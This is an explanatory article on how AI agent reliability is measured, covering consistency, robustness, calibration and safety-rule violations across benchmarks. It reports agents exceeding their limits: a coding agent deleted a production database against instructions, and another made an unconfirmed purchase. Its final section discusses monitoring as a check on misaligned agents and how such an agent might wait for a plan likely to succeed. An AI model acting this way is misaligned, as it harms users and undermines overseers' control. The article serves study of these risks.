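A benchmark's overall score can stay steady across runs while results on individual scenarios change. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect the limits of their authority, ran five models five times each. On average, a single run's score differed from the five-run mean by 3.0 percentage points. But in a smaller test with 15 pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same result in all five runs on only 80% of the pairs, and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 93%.

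### Four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems that must not fail, and turns them into twelve measures for agents.

| Dimension | What it asks | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same outcome, by similar steps and at a similar cost? | Five runs of every task |
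| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently? | Artificial faults, altered formats and five rewordings of every task |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how serious is it? | GPT-4o read the record of each run |

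Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions from GAIA require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

The latest version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). It includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but none of today's leading models. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could. This removes deliberate randomness but not the rounding effects that Thinking Machines described.

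If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

*C* = (2*p̂* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

Under the corrected formula, a task gets a consistency score of 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task the agent fails all five times also scores 1, because the outcome is always the same. The original formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, explains the correction.

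Two agents can both be right 60% of the time but differ widely in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores about 0.23 on average over five runs. This matters because a company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

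### What changed in two years

They conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of development but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The table compares the oldest model with one of the newest on τ-bench, using figures from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

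| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Robustness (all kinds) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |

With only 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The clearest gain across the newer models, especially Anthropic's, is a large improvement in calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. The 2024 model was usually confident even though it was usually wrong.

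Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Guessing would score 0.5. An agent that solves 80 out of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which 20 answers to check. On GAIA, discrimination has not clearly improved and has fallen for some recent models. The most accurate agent there, with 79.2% accuracy, had a discrimination score of 0.57, while the least accurate scored 0.73, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*.

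The study's combined measure of predictability does not make this problem obvious. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench, but an agent with the same 79.5% accuracy would also have scored 0.84 (1 − 0.795 × 0.205) if it had reported 79.5% confidence on every task.

Rewording a request caused more trouble than technical faults did. GPT-4o rewrote each GAIA question in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. Agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy, and the accuracy of the agent with the highest overall reliability dropped from 68.5% to about 53%. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline's booking system allows only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA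 question may start an entirely different search.

Some of the rewordings may have changed the task. In one of the paper's examples, "3 checked bags" became three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. That example comes from a different style of rewording than the one used for the main results, but the same model wrote both. The only filter the paper describes removed formatting errors and very short texts.

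The result for technical faults is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers' program introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but in their pseudocode it retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. This means 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent, or about 2% of all calls. An agent that made ten calls would have an 81% chance of never seeing a fault. In addition, nine in ten of the faults were explicit errors such as time-outs, and Sethi and colleagues found that explicit errors caused no false reports. We therefore learn little from the test about how agents handle a tool that returns nothing and reports no error.

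Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs vary more. That is plausible, but small models also count as consistent when they fail a task every time. On GAIA, the least accurate agent tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84, but an operator would hardly call it reliable when its accuracy was 12.9%.

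### How the scores could understate progress

Haiku's accuracy on τ-bench was 20.5% and GPT-5.5's was 79.5%, which are equally far from 50%. If all tasks were equally hard for a given model, the formula would give both models the same expected consistency. But the chance of succeeding five times in a row would have risen from practically zero to 32%, a difference a customer would notice. The choice of formula explains part of the flat trend, since an agent that improves from mostly failing to mostly succeeding has to pass through a stage of mixed results.

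The robustness score also leaves almost no room for improvement. It makes up a third of overall reliability, and Haiku already scored 0.98 on τ-bench, so improving robustness to a perfect score would have raised overall reliability by less than 0.01.

Another ninth of the overall score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time. This consistency matters to an auditor who has to approve a procedure, but an agent may serve two customers equally well even if it checks the fare first for one and the customer's identity first for the other. Agents usually chose similar actions across runs but varied their order. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving this measure out where variety is useful.

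Faulty answer keys can make a good agent look overconfident by marking its confident, correct answers wrong. Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks raised predictability and safety scores for nearly all agents. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad grading can't explain the whole result.

The choice of harness may matter more. The study used only one per benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% in the general-purpose harness that the study used for GAIA and 42% in one built for the test, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It scored 78% in Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5*. After correcting some grading errors by hand, Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, declared the benchmark solved. These scores measure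 accuracy, and nobody has repeated the reliability tests in Claude Code, so we don't know whether consistency would improve as much.

Other flaws pushed the scores the opposite way. Before the final version, agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the same computer or on websites that had copied the benchmark. The team closed these routes and also fixed a missing piece of software that had made every spreadsheet task fail. (An agent that always fails on spreadsheets is, by the formula, perfectly consistent on them.)

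Rabanser and colleagues argue that equally accurate agents can differ a great deal in consistency, and their data support this. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60, while an agent with an accuracy of 68.5% scored 0.84. The gap in accuracy is much too small to explain the gap in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues agree that consistency will stop being a separate concern once agents are accurate enough, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent, but they say current agents are far from that point.

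The evidence that newer agents are barely more reliable is mixed. On τ-bench, reliability improved more than this claim suggests, and most of the improvement came from calibration. The evidence is stronger on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

### Correct work that breaks a safety rule

Agents also break fewer rules than they used to. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 6%. But the average severity of a violation fell only from 0.70 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is the worst. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

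In ShellBench, 17.1% of all attempts failed at least one safety requirement, such as withholding private information from an email reply. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports a rate of 15.7% in November, and the rise since then probably comes from the seven models that Koc and colleagues added. Of the 40,871 attempts that got everything else right, 4,560 (11.2%) failed a safety requirement. A user who checked only whether the agent had done the job would have accepted all 4,560.

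Failing a requirement is different from causing harm. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed because their plan did not account for picking up a child from school, but no real child was involved. People who rechecked a sample of the grader's safety verdicts agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. The true rate could be lower than 17.1% because some failures were false alarms. It could also be higher, because passes are much more common than failures and even a small share of wrong passes could add up.

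### When a weakness is also a safeguard

Rabanser and colleagues cite two accidents caused by unreliable agents. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking its user to confirm. They argue that the more independently an agent acts, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but it could do a lot of damage working alone.

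The same weaknesses limit the harm an agent could do on purpose. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR reviewed this claim in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

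Limited capability can protect people because errors compound in a harmful plan as they do in any long task. If a plan has eight stages and a mistake at any stage exposes it, raising the agent's success rate per stage from 90% to 99% increases its chance of completing the plan from 43% to 92%. An improvement that made a refund agent dependable would therefore also more than double the harmful plan's chance of success.

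This protection works only if somebody notices the failures. If an agent's plan has a 10% chance of working, the agent has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If its operators catch the first failure and shut it down, the chance stays at 10%. An unreliable agent with poor monitoring may therefore be more dangerous than a somewhat more reliable one with good monitoring.

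The other safeguards did not reassure METR. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. The warning might therefore come late if agents became capable enough to be dangerous.

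The margin is already shrinking on some tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents can now complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Rebuilding a program is very different from deceiving a company's staff for weeks, but both require an agent to keep a long task on track.

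None of this justifies keeping agents unreliable, since accidents are happening now and competitors would probably fix the weaknesses anyway. But it matters which weaknesses developers fix first. An agent that obeys rules and reports its doubts honestly is easier to control, while one that carries out long plans without mistakes is more useful but also more dangerous if its goals are bad. Better discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, would show users which answers to check, but a misaligned agent might use it to wait for a plan that would succeed. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.
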